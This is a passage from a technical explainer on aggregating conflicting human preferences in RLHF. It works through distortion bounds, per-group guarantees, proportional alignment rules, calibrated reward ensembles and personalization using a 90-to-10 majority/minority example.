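up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, it is of order $b$, which matches the best possible result up to a constant. An answer that is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy's output implies a $B$ of at least 6.9, so even a large mismatch costs far less than exponential growth would suggest. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

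This greatly weakens the case against RLHF as a utilitarian method, at least when annotators compare answers from the model that developers are about to train. Datasets collected from other models may not meet this condition. The result does not protect minorities, however. In the original 90 to 10 example, a policy that always picks A achieves the best possible average and gives the minority nothing.

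### A distortion guarantee for every group

GLHF, the method that Brodkey and colleagues tested on coffee ratings, extends the distortion guarantee to each group separately. The theory covers one prompt with $m$ candidate answers and $K$ groups, which may overlap and together include every user. Developers must name the groups in advance and know which groups each user belongs to during training and use. Every user supplies one comparison, and every policy must stay within a KL divergence of $\tau$ from the reference policy.

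Their first theorem concerns comparisons and needs no assumption about utility. After $T$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no fixed distribution over answers beats the learned policy in any group $k$ by an average margin of more than

$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T p_k}} + \frac{8RH}{T p_k}.$$

The margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, and $p_k$ is the group's share of the population. $R$ is $m-1$ if the current policy helps determine which answers are compared, and $m(m-1)/2$ if every pair is equally likely. $H$ grows with $\tau$ but only logarithmically with the number of groups, so adding groups requires little extra data unless those groups are small.

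With four answers, six groups, $\tau = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, limiting the margin for a 10% group to 0.1 still takes about two million comparisons on a single prompt. With about 3,000, roughly the number in each training run of the coffee study, the formula gives a value above 1, which provides no guarantee.

The second result also assumes Bradley-Terry choices with a common $b$. As the number of comparisons grows, each group's distortion then falls to at most the factor in Gölz and colleagues' lower bound. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better factor when group membership carries no information about preferences.

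A third theorem gives a stronger guarantee for groups whose members mostly agree. Let $W_k^*$ be the highest average utility that a fixed distribution over answers could give group $k$, and let $S_k$ be how much more its members would get on average if each received their own favourite. With unlimited comparisons, the group gets at least

$$W_k^* - \left(\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}} - 1\right) S_k .$$

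If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, $S_k$ is zero and the group gets the best result it could. In the three-answer example, the policy would give A to the majority and B to the minority, and everyone would have a reward of 1. If the named groups are instead two regions with the same 90 to 10 split, $S_k$ is 0.1. At $b = 5$, each region is guaranteed an average reward of 0.75, out of a possible 0.9, but the minority in each region can still get no reward.

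### Population-proportional alignment

The proportional rule does not single out a worst group, but it requires each answer's share of first choices, which cannot always be worked out from comparisons. In the example, A beats both alternatives 90% of the time, and C beats B 90% of the time. The same figures would result if 80% of people ranked the answers A, C, B, 10% ranked them B, A, C, and 10% ranked them C, A, B. The rule should give C no weight in the example's population but 10% in this one.

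Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, approximate the proportional rule from comparisons alone, without group labels or annotator identities. For each answer $y_i$, they find the lowest win rate $u_i$ against any rival. No more than a share $u_i$ of people can have $y_i$ as their favourite, because those people choose it in every comparison. The policy is proportional to these upper limits:

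$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the example, the limits are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for each of the others, so the policy picks A 82% of the time, and B and C 9% each. The policy picks every answer with probability at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ times the share of people who like it best. This factor is 91% here, and developers can compute it from their data, but it can be much lower in other populations. With $M$ answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a factor above $2/M$ for every population, which is 20% for ten answers.

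Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share $w$ can never raise the probability of its favourite above $(1+w)/2$. For a group of 10%, this is a weak limit of 55%, but a tighter limit that depends on the data is 10% in the example. The minority can reach 10% by claiming to like C least, but its expected reward would then fall from 0.15 to 0.10 because the policy would no longer pick C.

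No rule can be proportional in this sense and always pick an answer that beats every other by majority vote. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy won 60% of comparisons with a random choice of film, while RLHF won 78%. Every film received at least 49% of its supporters' share under the proportional policy, but under RLHF at least one film with supporters received nothing. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same trade-off between proportionality and popularity was clear for questions about favourite colours. It was much less clear for general instructions, where GPT-4.1 had to classify the answers.

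The method assumes that everyone chooses consistently. With noisy choices at $b = 1$, even an answer that nobody likes wins at least 27% of its comparisons, so it would get a substantial share. The rule also uses only first choices. The minority in the example would much prefer C to a one-in-ten chance of B, but an exactly proportional policy never produces C.

### Reward ensembles that reproduce disagreement

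In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object to predefined groups because people with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply, and because preferences vary with context. They replace the single reward model with a weighted ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Several people should judge the same pair so that developers can see how annotators split, but nobody has to record who those people were.

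In the example, an ensemble is calibrated if it gives a weight of 0.9 to a function that ranks the answers A, C, B and a weight of 0.1 to one that ranks them B, C, A. The three rankings of the alternative population above also form a calibrated ensemble. A calibrated ensemble therefore reproduces the pattern of disagreement but may not recover the real groups.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, but about $1/\varepsilon$ functions are enough for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove functions that disagree with most annotators with limited loss of calibration. They intend this as a safeguard against extreme views, but it could also remove a minority's views. In the example, the minority's function disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, compared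 with 10% for the majority's. Removing the minority's function raises the squared error by only 0.01.

Calibration also doesn't determine how to use the ensemble. Developers can train one policy for each reward function and sample a policy by weight, which gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, as the proportional rule does. They can combine the policies' answers into a consensus, which might resemble C. Or they can let users pick the policy that suits them, which would give everyone a reward of 1.

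### Personalization

Giving each user a different answer removes most of the conflict, since no group has to accept another group's choice. It also requires the most information, whether a history of the person's choices, a written profile or at least reliable group memberships. If the system mistakes a minority user for a member of the majority, that user gets A and a reward of 0, while C would have given 0.7. With C as the only alternative, personalizing gives this user a higher average reward only if the guess is right more than 70% of the time.

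Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalization can reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarization. This is one reason they prefer a small ensemble to a separate model for each person. Brodkey and colleagues instead limit personalization by keeping every user's answers close to a common reference policy.

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone, such as a public document or the default answer to a user the system has no information about. For these, developers still have to choose between A, C and a lottery.
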